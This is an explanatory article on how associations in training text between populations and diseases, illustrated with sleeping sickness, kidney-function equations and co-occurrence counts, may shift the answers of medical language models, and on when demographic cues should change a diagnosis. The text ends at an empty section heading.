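# How learned links between populations and diseases can shift the answers of medical language models

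## Sleeping sickness, Africa and what a language model learns from text

Medical language models answer health questions in ordinary prose. They learn about disease from text, where some diseases are often mentioned alongside particular regions and peoples, as sleeping sickness is with Africa. These associations could wrongly influence a diagnosis. A model might favour sleeping sickness because a case description calls the patient Congolese, even if the patient grew up in Brussels and has never been near the fly that carries the parasite. In this example, "Congolese" is a demographic cue, meaning wording that signals a patient's race, sex, nationality, place or language.

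Some cues carry medical information. A good doctor asks where a patient has lived or travelled, because this affects which infections they could have caught. If a model's answer changes with the country in the case, the model may be using epidemiology sensibly or repeating a pattern in its training text, and the changed answer looks the same either way.

### How a model learns that words go together

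Developers start with a huge collection of text, such as web pages, books and journal articles, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training software then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The software slightly adjusts the model's parameters (billions of numbers) in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

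Suppose that the words "sleeping sickness is endemic in" occur 100 times in the collection and that "Africa" follows 80 times. The average penalty over those 100 places is lowest when the model gives "Africa" a probability of 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the text. No step in training checks why two words occur together or whether their frequency in the text resembles any frequency in the world.

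Counts of exact phrases would help a language model little, because most sentences it processes are new. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists. Later stages of the computation combine these lists across a whole passage, so "tsetse", "Congo" and "sleepy during the day" can each raise the probability of "trypanosomiasis" several lines later. The link can also run the other way, with the name of the disease making African place names more probable, though the two effects need not be equally strong.

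Developers usually build a medical model by training a general model further, either on medical text with the same prediction task or on questions paired with good answers, which is called fine-tuning. Some leave the parameters unchanged and put instructions and a few sample cases into the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. None of these methods erases everything the general model learned. An association from the first round of training can persist unless later training weakens it, and medical writing about sleeping sickness presumably mentions Africa at least as often as general writing does.

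Specialised training has not reliably produced better answers either. In *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) tested 30 models on questions they had gathered from over 60 medical schools in 16 countries, and found that general models scored higher than biomedical models of similar size. They suggest that the open biomedical models may have been too small, or that such models may overfit, meaning that they learn quirks of their training data that do not hold for new material. Overfitting would matter for diagnosis because an exaggerated link between a population and a disease is such a quirk. Even GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the test, scored almost nine points lower on the African experts' questions than on questions modelled on the US licensing exam. Olatunji and colleagues think the make-up of the training data may be responsible.

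Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues (2024) found the same ordering in *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases*. Gemini Ultra, a general model from Google, named the right disease in 61.5% of their cases, against 47.9% for MedLM Medium, a Google model specialised for health. They attributed the gap mainly to model size. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the scores are out of date, but medical models are still made from general ones in much the same way.

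### The parasite, the fly and the two forms

Sleeping sickness (human African trypanosomiasis) is an infection with single-celled parasites of the genus *Trypanosoma*. A tsetse fly picks up the parasite from an infected person or animal and passes it on when it bites someone else. According to the World Health Organization fact sheet *Trypanosomiasis, human African (sleeping sickness)* (2023), the flies live in sub-Saharan Africa and only certain species transmit the disease. The people most at risk live in the countryside and farm, fish, herd or hunt.

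At first the parasites multiply under the skin and in the blood and lymph. The patient has bouts of fever, headaches, swollen lymph nodes, joint pain and itching. Malaria can cause many of the same symptoms. Later the parasites cross into the brain, and more distinctive signs appear: confusion, changed behaviour, poor coordination and the disturbed sleep that gives the disease its name. Without treatment, the disease is nearly always fatal. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by finding the parasite in body fluids under a microscope.

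Two subspecies of *Trypanosoma brucei* cause different forms of sleeping sickness. *Trypanosoma brucei gambiense* occurs in west and central Africa and causes a slow disease that a person can carry for months or years without major symptoms. *Trypanosoma brucei rhodesiense* occurs in eastern and southern Africa and causes an acute disease, with first symptoms a few weeks or months after infection. The review *Advances and challenges in the diagnosis of human and animal african trypanosomiases* explains that the gambiense form spreads mainly among people, while the rhodesiense form comes predominantly from animals. Gambiense accounts for over 95% of reported cases, according to Kaiser (2026) in *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*.

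The disease is also extremely patchy. WHO notes that many regions with tsetse flies have no sleeping sickness, and that the number of new cases can differ from one village to the next. It estimated that 55 million people were at risk in 2016–2020, of whom only 3 million were at moderate or high risk. As of 2023, it listed 15 countries, including Senegal, Rwanda and Mozambique, that had reported no cases for over a decade. Yet during the late twentieth-century epidemic, the prevalence (the share of a population that has a disease at a given time) reached 50% in several villages in Angola, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan. A doctor who knows only that a patient is African therefore knows very little about the patient's risk, and could learn much more from knowing the village.

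Exposure, meaning contact with the cause of the disease, puts people at risk, and visitors get bitten too. *Notes from the Field*, by Wendt, Tobolowsky and colleagues, describes a US traveller who came home from Zimbabwe in August 2024 and fell ill with the rhodesiense form. Three people from other countries who had travelled to the same region also caught it. A model that relied on the patient's nationality, when the itinerary was the useful clue, could easily have missed the American case.

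### Common in text, rare in people

Sleeping sickness has become very rare. Health authorities recorded 546 gambiense cases worldwide in 2024, 330 of them in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to *Cost-effectiveness of end-game strategies against sleeping sickness*. WHO's 2025 global report on neglected tropical diseases lists 24 cases of the rhodesiense form in 2023, from Ethiopia, Malawi, Tanzania and Zambia. Both figures were higher in 2022, when there were 799 gambiense and 38 rhodesiense cases, 837 in total, according to a WHO press release carried by the news site allAfrica.

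Malaria is far more common than sleeping sickness. WHO estimates that there were 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. About 94% of the cases were in WHO's African Region, which covers most of the continent. That is some 265 million cases, or roughly 485,000 for every case of gambiense sleeping sickness reported that year. Even the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more sleeping sickness than any other country, recorded more than 26 million malaria infections in 2025 (Boechat, 2026, *DRC records nearly 30,000 malaria deaths in 2025*). That is nearly 80,000 for each gambiense case there in 2024.

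The comparison is a little unfair, since the worldwide malaria figure is an estimate and the sleeping sickness figure counts only detected cases. In 1998, countries reported almost 40,000 cases of sleeping sickness, but WHO estimated that another 300,000 went undetected. Even if the true number today were ten times the reported one, malaria would still be nearly 50,000 times as common in the region.

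It is easy to confuse the probability that a person with sleeping sickness caught it in Africa with the probability that a person in Africa has the disease. The first is close to 1, because the disease spreads naturally nowhere else. The second is very small. With about 1.5 billion people on the continent, 546 cases a year is one new reported case for every 2.7 million people. A diagnosis needs something like the second probability (Bayes' rule connects the two), refined by where exactly the patient has been and by the findings of the case. Text about sleeping sickness is full of evidence for the first. Even the disease's formal name includes "African", so each use of it repeats the pairing.

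A model trained on text about Africa in general would, in principle, learn that most African patients have something other than sleeping sickness. Far more is written about malaria, but the text is unlikely to reflect that malaria cases outnumber sleeping sickness cases by hundreds of thousands to one. Writers choose diseases that are deadly, strange or newly treatable, so an ordinary case of malaria is rarely written up, while the traveller from Zimbabwe was the subject of a published report. If a model estimates how common a disease is partly from how often people write about it, a rare but much-discussed disease will seem more common than it is.

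This problem may get worse over time. Reported cases of sleeping sickness fell by 98% between 1999 and 2024, according to WHO, but a text collection that includes articles from the epidemic years still describes a continent with tens of thousands of patients a year. A model can learn about the decline from newer text and report it correctly when asked, yet it may still overestimate the chance of sleeping sickness when it reads about a feverish patient from Kinshasa.

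### From a pairing in text to a changed diagnosis

The suspected chain from text to diagnosis has three links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Text pairs a region with a disease.** Researchers can check this by counting how often the two terms appear near each other in a training collection, provided that the developer has made the collection public. A count shows what was there to learn. It cannot show what a model did learn.
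2. **The model stores the pair.** One way to look for this is to ask a model to invent typical patients with a disease and then compare their race, sex or nationality with real patient statistics. Another is to go inside the model, find internal activity that corresponds to a population, alter it and watch what happens to the answers. A stored pair may be harmless, since a model that could not connect sleeping sickness with Africa would be a poor medical reference.
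3. **A demographic cue moves the answer in a case where it has no bearing.** This calls for counterfactual edits, in which a researcher changes one detail of a case, such as the patient's race, and holds everything else fixed. The researcher also has to know how often the answer changes after a meaningless rewording, and whether the edited detail really was irrelevant.

A prevalence shortcut is an answer that rests on a learned link between a population and a disease instead of on the findings of the case. Establishing one for sleeping sickness would require tracing the disease's pairing with Africa through a single model, from its training text to its answers. Evidence for each step separately is weaker, because a model can store a pairing that never affects its diagnoses, and a cue can shift an answer for reasons that have little to do with how often two words appeared together. No published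 study appears to have traced the sleeping sickness link in this way, so the example illustrates a hypothesis rather than a measured result.

Asiedu and colleagues wrote the case that comes closest to a test. A 28-year-old man has fever, severe headaches, aching muscles, a rash and confusion, and he has been falling asleep during the day. He lives in Uige, a province of Angola, and owns domestic animals. In one variant he lives in San Francisco. In others he still lives in Uige but is described as Asian, Black or White.

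Moving the man to San Francisco removes most of his chance of encountering a tsetse fly, so it would be reasonable for a model to drop sleeping sickness. The racial variants come closer to the third link in the chain, since a man's race does not alter his exposure if he lives in the same place and does the same things. Across all the diseases they tested, Asiedu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in Gemini Ultra's accuracy between the races. That result is hard to apply to sleeping sickness because the instructions they gave the model included two solved examples, and one was this same case, word for word, with "Sleeping sickness" as the answer. A model could get every racial variant right by copying that answer. They also scored only whether the single diagnosis was correct, which would hide smaller shifts in the model's probabilities, and they did not examine Gemini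 Ultra's training text.

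## When a demographic detail should change a diagnosis

Whether a demographic detail should change a diagnosis depends on how much it alters the patient's risk and on how strong the other evidence is. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two. It takes its simplest form in odds, meaning the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that the patient does not:

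posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of the disease before anyone considers the findings of the case. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. If 50% of people with a disease have a certain rash and 5% of other people have it, the rash has a likelihood ratio of 10. The posterior odds are the odds of the disease after taking the finding into account.

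### Two patients with the same findings

Suppose one patient lives in a district where sleeping sickness still occurs and has a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 of having it. Another lives where the disease is almost unknown and has a prior of 1 in 10 million. The table gives each patient's probability of having the disease after identical findings. The priors and the likelihood ratios in the table are illustrative.

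| Likelihood ratio of the findings | Prior of 1 in 100,000 | Prior of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | about 91% | about 9% |
| 1 billion | about 99.99% | about 99% |

A likelihood ratio of 10 might come from a few vague symptoms, and neither patient should get the diagnosis. If the ratio is one billion, the evidence is something that almost never occurs without the disease, such as a microscope slide showing the parasite. Both patients should then get the diagnosis, even though one started with a hundredth of the other's risk.

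The effect of the prior is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because multiplying odds becomes adding log-odds. The two patients differ by ln 100, or about 4.6, in every row of the table. But a doctor who diagnoses whatever is more likely than not would diagnose them differently only if the likelihood ratio were between about 100,000 and 10 million. Vague symptoms have ratios far below that range and decisive tests have ratios above it, so the right diagnosis seldom differs.

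The right next step may differ between the two patients more often than the right diagnosis does. If a blood test is worth doing whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1 in 1,000, only one of them should be tested when the likelihood ratio is between about 100 and 10,000, a range that a cluster of suggestive symptoms could reach. A model could therefore be right to recommend the test for only one patient but wrong to give the two different diagnoses.

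### Warranted and unwarranted shifts

Demographic sensitivity is any change in a model's answer when a demographic cue changes and the rest of the case does not. Part of that change may be a warranted shift, which real differences in disease risk justify. The remainder is the unwarranted shift:

unwarranted shift = (model's log-odds with cue A − model's log-odds with cue B) − (true log-odds with cue A − true log-odds with cue B)

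Suppose a model gives the two patients probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million after the vague symptoms. Its log-odds differ by about 6.9, but the difference in true risk justifies only 4.6. The unwarranted shift is therefore 2.3, which means the model has exaggerated the ratio of the odds tenfold. A model that gave both patients the same probability would have an unwarranted shift of −4.6, so ignoring a relevant detail also counts as an error.

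The true risks have to describe people who are alike in everything else the case mentions. A patient's nationality should therefore matter less when the case includes more information about exposure. If both patients have spent their whole lives in Brussels, describing one as "Congolese" justifies almost no shift towards sleeping sickness.

If the findings are equally strong evidence in both groups, the likelihood ratios cancel and the warranted shift is the difference between the prior log-odds. That assumption can fail. In *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 1,248 US adults with chronic kidney disease. Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, than other participants of the same age and sex whose kidneys worked equally well. A given creatinine level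 therefore meant something slightly different in the two groups. For cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter, the difference was 0.03%, indistinguishable from zero. When a finding's meaning differs between groups, the warranted shift also includes the logarithm of one group's likelihood ratio divided by the other's.

Research on bias in medical language models often does not ask whether a demographic detail should change the diagnosis. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies and reported that 22 had found bias. It defined demographic bias as systematic variation in a model's outputs by characteristics such as gender, race or age. By that definition, a model that suggests prostate cancer only for men is biased. The count shows that models are sensitive to demographic cues, but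 not how much of that sensitivity is unwarranted.

Even a well-controlled comparison can leave it unclear whether a demographic detail should have changed a model's answer. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two healthy ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The children differed in one demographic detail, and the prompt said that all other conditions were equal. Most models usually chose a Black or Hispanic child over a White one. US surveys do find more obesity among Black and Hispanic children, but some of that gap presumably reflects income and neighbourhood, which the prompt seemingly held equal. The models also chose a child without estimating the difference in risk, so the test could not distinguish a model that exaggerated the gap tenfold from one that had it right.

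When the children differed in where they lived, models from Western developers tended to pick the rural child, while models from Chinese developers tended to pick the urban child. Both could be right, because the rural-urban pattern varies between countries and the prompt didn't specify a country. Whether a demographic detail should change the answer depends on which population is being considered.

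### Four ways to misuse a demographic detail

A model can exaggerate a real difference in risk between populations. Ancestry does affect the risk of sickle cell disease, for example. The gene variant behind this inherited blood disorder became common where malaria was common, because carrying one copy protects against malaria. Those places include much of west and central Africa, but also parts of India, the Middle East and the Mediterranean. A model should give the disease more weight when an anaemic child with bone pain has Nigerian parents. It would be exaggerating if it named sickle cell disease for every Black patient with sore joints, or dismissed it because a patient was Greek.

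Race is a crude guide to diagnosis. The US health policy organisation KFF notes in *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* that some diseases are more common in people with certain genetic ancestry, but that ancestry matches social categories of race poorly. Williams (2023) disputes the poor match in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, citing evidence that self-reported race predicts a person's continental ancestry with more than 96% accuracy. But continental ancestry is too coarse a guide to sickle cell disease, because the variant is common in Nigeria and rare in much of southern Africa. A haemoglobin test shows whether an individual patient has the disease.

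Another mistake is to use identity in place of exposure. A woman who was born in Ghana and has lived in Norway for thirty years develops a fever. If she has not travelled, her risk of having recently caught malaria is about the same as her Norwegian neighbours'. A model that puts malaria near the top of its list because she is Ghanaian makes this mistake. Her birthplace is still relevant to sickle cell disease, and to infections such as hepatitis B that can persist from childhood. It is also a good reason to ask whether she has visited Ghana recently, since a trip would make malaria more likely.

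Models can also let a prior override decisive evidence. Suppose a Norwegian tourist comes home from an affected district with a fever, and a laboratory finds trypanosomes in her blood. On the illustrative figures above, the blood result adds about 20.7 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of one billion), while a hundredfold lower prior subtracts only 4.6, so her nationality cannot change the answer. If a model gives the right diagnosis for a Congolese patient with the same result but suggests influenza for the tourist, it must have exaggerated the prior or given the result too little weight. Before the blood test, her itinerary would have been a better guide than her nationality, as it was for the American traveller who fell ill after visiting Zimbabwe.

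Finally, a model can apply a demographic cue to a question where it is irrelevant. If a drug's dose is 10 mg per kilogram, a child who weighs 20 kg needs 200 mg, whatever the child's race. A patient's race should likewise not change the answer to a question about what a document contains. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, gave models hospital notes and asked whether they contained evidence of conditions such as uterine fibroids. Fibroids are more common in Black women, but Ahsan and Wallace argue that this should not affect what a model finds in one patient's history.

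Dosing is less clear-cut for drugs that the kidneys remove, because the dose depends on how well the kidneys work. For about two decades, the standard estimate of kidney function from a blood test included the patient's race. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of US pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide change to race-free estimates for medication decisions. A model that adjusts a dose for race may be repeating what was in medical textbooks until recently.

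### The dispute over race in kidney equations

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so doctors usually estimate it from blood creatinine, age and sex. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces how race entered the calculation. Researchers had found that Black Americans had more creatinine in their blood than White Americans with the same measured GFR. A 1999 equation therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.21 for Black patients, and its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, multiplied it by 1.159.

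The race adjustment in the 2009 equation for estimating kidney function could move a patient across a threshold for diagnosis or treatment. If a creatinine level gave a White man an estimate of 52, the same level gave a Black man of the same age an estimate of 60, just high enough to avoid a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease on that measure. An estimate of 18 for a White man became 21 for a Black man, and international guidelines recommend listing patients for a transplant at 20 or below.

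The multiplier changed how a finding was interpreted without changing the prior probability of disease. It made kidney disease look less likely in Black patients, even though Black Americans develop kidney failure at two to four times the rate of White Americans. A language model could therefore make two opposite mistakes with the word "Black". It could overestimate the chance of kidney disease because the word and the disease often appear together in text, or underestimate it by applying the old multiplier.

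Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, makes the general case for using race. A doctor who knows a patient's risk given both race and some other facts *x* can still make every decision that was possible knowing only the risk given *x*. Patients as a whole therefore cannot do worse, and they do better wherever race changes the best decision. Manski adds that this holds whether race is biological or social, and even if no one has shown that race causes anything. Doctors similarly ask about relatives with breast cancer without knowing how much of the risk comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings.

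His argument explicitly assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that one patient's care does not affect another's. Both assumptions are harder to defend for kidney disease, because the accuracy of the multiplier was disputed and a kidney given to one patient is not available to another.

Evidence on accuracy from the United States partly supports keeping race in creatinine equations. When Hsu and colleagues left race out of one, the equation underestimated Black participants' GFR by a median of 4.0, compared with 1.1 when they included it. The share of estimates within 10% of the measured value fell from 42% to 31%, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Replacing race with body measurements and other factors that affect creatinine removed only about a third of the difference.

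Williams makes a similar complaint about the race-free 2021 equation. By his figures, the 2009 equation overestimated GFR by 3.7 in Black people and by 0.5 in everyone else. The 2021 equation underestimates it by 3.6 in Black people and overestimates it by 3.9 in everyone else. The average error for Black patients has stayed about the same size but changed direction, while the error for other patients has grown. He cites projections that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.5 million non-Black adults and newly give it to 434,000 Black adults.

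Mohottige and colleagues object to how the multiplier came about. In the study behind the 1999 equation, staff assigned ethnicity by skin colour and counted 127 Hispanic, Asian and other participants as White. The researchers justified the adjustment by saying that Black people have more muscle, but they relied on studies with unrepresentative samples and poor measurements. The equations were also substantially biased in Ghana and South Africa, and the multiplier overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. If the multiplier captured something about Black people in general, it should have worked in these populations too.

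Williams replies that Americans and Africans differ in build. Average fat-free mass, which is mostly muscle, is 58.6 kg among Black people in the United States and 47.5 kg in Ghana, so the adjustment could be right in one country and wrong in the other. This is a reasonable defence of using the adjustment in the United States, but it also implies that "Black" was a proxy for something more specific, and that the Ghanaian-born woman in Norway would probably get a worse estimate if a doctor or a model applied the adjustment to her.

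Overestimating kidney function can delay a patient's transplant. Since July 2022, US transplant centres have had to recalculate Black candidates' waiting time with a race-free equation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one centre. Waiting time increased for 109 of them, by 2.7 years on average, while 104 lacked the laboratory records to qualify. If Williams is right that the new equation underestimates kidney function in Black patients, the added time partly reflects that error as well as the old equation's overestimate. Even so, the gains are large for people whose place in the queue decides when they get a kidney.

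Better measurement can make much of the argument over using race unnecessary. Hsu and colleagues found that estimates of kidney function based on cystatin C without race were about as accurate as those based on creatinine with race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that equations combining both substances had the same average error, −1.8, in Black and non-Black participants, though the figure for Black participants was much less certain. The National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) recommended wider use of cystatin C along with the race-free creatinine equation.

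Medicine is moving away from using race in other areas too, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that US health systems differ in how far they have adopted the 2021 kidney equation. The professional federation of European laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients, according to *Cystatin C*.

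In heart disease, US guidelines replaced a calculator that used race with the race-free PREVENT equations in March 2026. The physician LaShyra Nolen welcomed the change in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) and suggested that removing race had made the science more accurate. But PREVENT also draws on newer data from 6 million patients and includes kidney health, diabetes and zip code, so it is hard to credit any improvement to the removal of race alone. The change fits better with *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023), which recommends considering the social and environmental conditions that race has stood in for. A language model that followed this recommendation would give weight to the patient's history and surroundings, and use group averages only when those are missing.

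### Why identical answers can harm patients

Demographic parity is a fairness rule that requires a model to give positive answers at the same rate in every group. Suppose a disease affects 300 of every 100,000 people in one group and 3 of every 100,000 in another (again, illustrative numbers). A perfect model would break the rule. To obey it, the model could miss 297 patients per 100,000 people in the first group, wrongly diagnose 297 healthy people per 100,000 in the second, or make some of both errors. Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity for clinical models for this kind of reason, and aim only to stop a model from relying on race where it is irrelevant.

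Other definitions of fairness can conflict with it, such as equal opportunity, which requires a model to detect the same share of true cases in each group. The perfect model in the example meets this requirement because it finds everyone who is ill. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) reports a tension between the two definitions in models trained on real patient records.

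A different rule would leave the rates unchanged and require the same answer for any two patients who differ only in race. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues tested this approach in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), using survey data on about 18,000 US adults to predict diabetes from age and body mass index alone. About 2% of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1% had diabetes, compared with slightly less than 1.5% of White patients with a predicted risk of 2%. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of roughly 1.5%, so relying on these predictions would leave some Asian patients without a test they should have and give some White patients a test they do not need. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives an example of the second error, in which a patient's estimated risk was 1.9% but the true figure for similar patients was 1.3%.

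The harm was smaller than those errors suggest. Coots and colleagues found that 84% of Asian patients and 93% to 97% of the other groups got the same advice with or without race in the model. Those whose advice changed were mostly near the threshold, where screening has little net value either way. They valued finding a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of a screening test. If the test costs $100, wrongly skipping it for someone with a 2% risk loses $140 of expected benefit and saves $100, for a net loss of $40. Averaged over everyone, using race was worth about $1.50 per person. Similarly, the two patients with different priors had different risks throughout, but the best decision was usually the same for both.

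Coots, Saghafian and colleagues extended the analysis to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. At least 95% of people got the same decision with or without race. The gains from using race grew when treatment was scarce, because the cut-off then depended on supply and many people below it would still have benefited. If only the quarter of people at highest risk could get statins, using race would give Black patients a benefit equal to about 80 extra successful treatments per 10,000 people. These estimates assume that the models using race were accurate, which is disputed.

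The ethical objections are also strongest when a treatment is in short supply. *Predictably unequal*, a paper on fairness in clinical prediction, distinguishes between helping patients choose their own treatment and deciding who receives a scarce good such as a donor organ. Using race to advise a patient about a statin takes nothing from anyone else, whereas using it to rank patients for a kidney helps some at the expense of others.

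Removing race can also substantially change individual decisions with little effect on average outcomes. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in feverish children under two. Using Bayes' rule, it first estimates a prior risk from the child's age, sex and symptoms, and recommends taking urine with a catheter if that risk reaches 2%. It then updates the risk with the urine results and recommends antibiotics if it reaches 5%. The original version also used race and gave Black children a lower risk. The revised version replaced race with the length of the fever and any earlier urinary infections.

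The revision brought detection rates for Black and non-Black children closer together. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. The average expected outcome, on a scale that combined the chances and harms of each possible result, barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. Because the revision changed three predictors at once, the study cannot isolate the effect of race, but it suggests that comparing detection rates is a poor substitute for checking what happens to patients.

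For sleeping sickness, the harm from requiring a model to give identical answers would depend heavily on which demographic detail it had to ignore. A model could ignore the race of the man from Uige, Angola, in Asiedu and colleagues' test case with almost no loss of accuracy. If it also had to ignore whether he lived in Uige or San Francisco, it would have to recommend blood tests for trypanosomes to many drowsy, feverish Californians or withhold them from all the Angolans who need them.

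## How often training text pairs diseases with groups

Researchers have counted how often diseases appear near words for race and sex in public training datasets. The counts are uneven across groups, but models do not reproduce them closely, so it is hard to attribute biased answers to raw frequency alone.

### Counting co-occurrences

Two terms co-occur when they appear within a set distance of each other. To count co-occurrences, researchers list the terms for each disease and each group, so that "high blood pressure" counts as hypertension and "African American" counts as Black. A program then finds every mention of a disease and checks for group terms in a window around it. A 100-word window covers the 50 words before the mention and the 50 after. Because the program counts words without analyzing what the sentence means, "Lupus is more common in Black women" and "Lupus is not confined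 to Black women" each add one to the count for lupus and Black people.

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text made for training language models. They counted how often 89 diseases were mentioned together with six race or ethnicity groups and three gender groups, in windows of 50, 100 and 250 tokens. White was the most mentioned racial or ethnic group for 87 of the 89 diseases, and Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders were usually mentioned least. Male terms were the most common gender terms for 59 diseases. The most mentioned group was the same at every window size.

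Only 15 of the 89 diseases had comparable figures for how common they really were in each group in the United States. Those figures came from a national health survey, in which Indigenous Americans had the highest rate for ten of the 15. The other available figures came from different years and places and often lacked a breakdown by race.

### Comparing two rankings

Chen and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau (τ), which is based on pairs. For every pair of groups, one checks whether both rankings put the same group ahead. If *C* pairs agree, *D* pairs disagree and there are *n* groups, then

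τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table shows Chen and colleagues' figures for arthritis. The last column is their rates multiplied by each group's share of the US population, so it is approximate.

| Group | Mentions near arthritis in the Pile | Share of these mentions | Cases per 10,000 people | Rough share of patients |
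|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37,163 | 54% | 2,200 | 66% |
| Black | 20,240 | 29% | 2,100 | 13% |
| Hispanic | 3,790 | 6% | 1,680 | 16% |
| Asian | 5,154 | 7% | 1,200 | 4% |
| Indigenous | 2,422 | 4% | 3,060 | 1% |

Five groups make ten pairs. White people rank above Black people in both mentions and rates, so the two rankings agree on that pair. White people rank above Indigenous people in mentions but below them in rates, so the rankings disagree on that pair. The rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on five, so τ is 0.

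Comparing mentions with arthritis rates is questionable, because a count of mentions is more like a count of patients than a rate, and most American arthritis patients are White because most Americans are. If the mentions are compared with each group's share of patients instead, eight pairs of groups are in the same order and two are not, so τ is 0.6 and the text no longer looks unrelated to who has arthritis. Black people are still mentioned too often and Hispanic people too rarely.

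The same problem affects the way Chen and colleagues tested models. They wrote ten sentence templates, each stating that a disease was common in some group, such as "Arthritis patients are usually White in America". For each group, they averaged the model's raw scores over the ten templates, then ranked the groups by that average. But the sample sentence describes which group makes up most of the patients, while they judged the rankings against the rate of disease within each group. A model that ranked the groups perfectly by their number of arthritis patients would get a τ of 0. This is the confusion described earlier between the chance that a sleeping sickness patient caught the disease in Africa and the chance that a person in Africa has it.

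### Whether models follow the counts

Models whose training text is fully known offer the best test of whether counts shape a model's rankings. Chen and colleagues used two such families, Pythia and Mamba, which had trained only on the Pile. At every size, the models' rankings barely correlated with real US rates.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the models' rankings matched the training text. Its introduction states that differences in the text "align with" the models' scores, whatever the model's size or design, but its results section calls the agreement on the top-ranked race group "generally poor". Pacific Islanders ranked last in both the models and the text. The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, while in the Pile, Indigenous people were second to last for 86 of the 89 diseases. The models' rankings usually matched the text better than they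 matched real disease rates, especially for gender, but larger models tended to match the text less. The match was no better for diseases that the text mentioned more often.

The results deserve more weight than the introduction. If raw counts determined a model's rankings, the pattern should have been clear in Pythia and Mamba, but it was not. This suggests that the number of nearby mentions is a poor summary of what a model learns from text. The training text may still be responsible for the rankings, since these models had no other source of information about race and disease.

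Chen and colleagues also tested widely used models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. None had a τ above 0.35 against real rates, and the median was −0.05. Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases. For arthritis, this ranking matched poorly with both the real rates (τ = −0.4) and the rough shares of patients (τ = −0.2).

A ranking that barely changes with the disease probably reflects how readily the model produces the word "Asian" in such sentences. A better test would subtract each group name's score in a sentence that mentions no particular disease. Without that correction, a low τ shows that the model's scores are a bad guide to prevalence, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned false links between particular diseases and groups.

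Further training did not make the rankings match real disease rates. In English, the basic version of Mistral 7B put Black people first for 51 diseases and White people first for 38. A version fine-tuned on sample conversations put Black people first for 2 and White people first for 87, while a version trained further on biomedical text put Black people first for 74 and White people first for 15. The τ against real rates was −0.20 for the basic model, −0.13 for the conversational one and −0.05 for the biomedical one. Yet both altered models kept nearly the same overall rankings as the basic one, so Black and White probably had similar scores and kept swapping places. That would make the top-ranked group an unreliable measure, because small changes in score could alter it.

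Changing the language had an even larger effect. Qwen1.5 7B put Asian people first for 78 diseases in English and for all 89 in Chinese, but in French it put Black people first for all 89. Disease rates among Americans don't depend on the language of the question, so the French rankings and the other two sets cannot both be right. Chen and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they suspect that the mix of text in the first round of training matters most.

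### The same method on another collection

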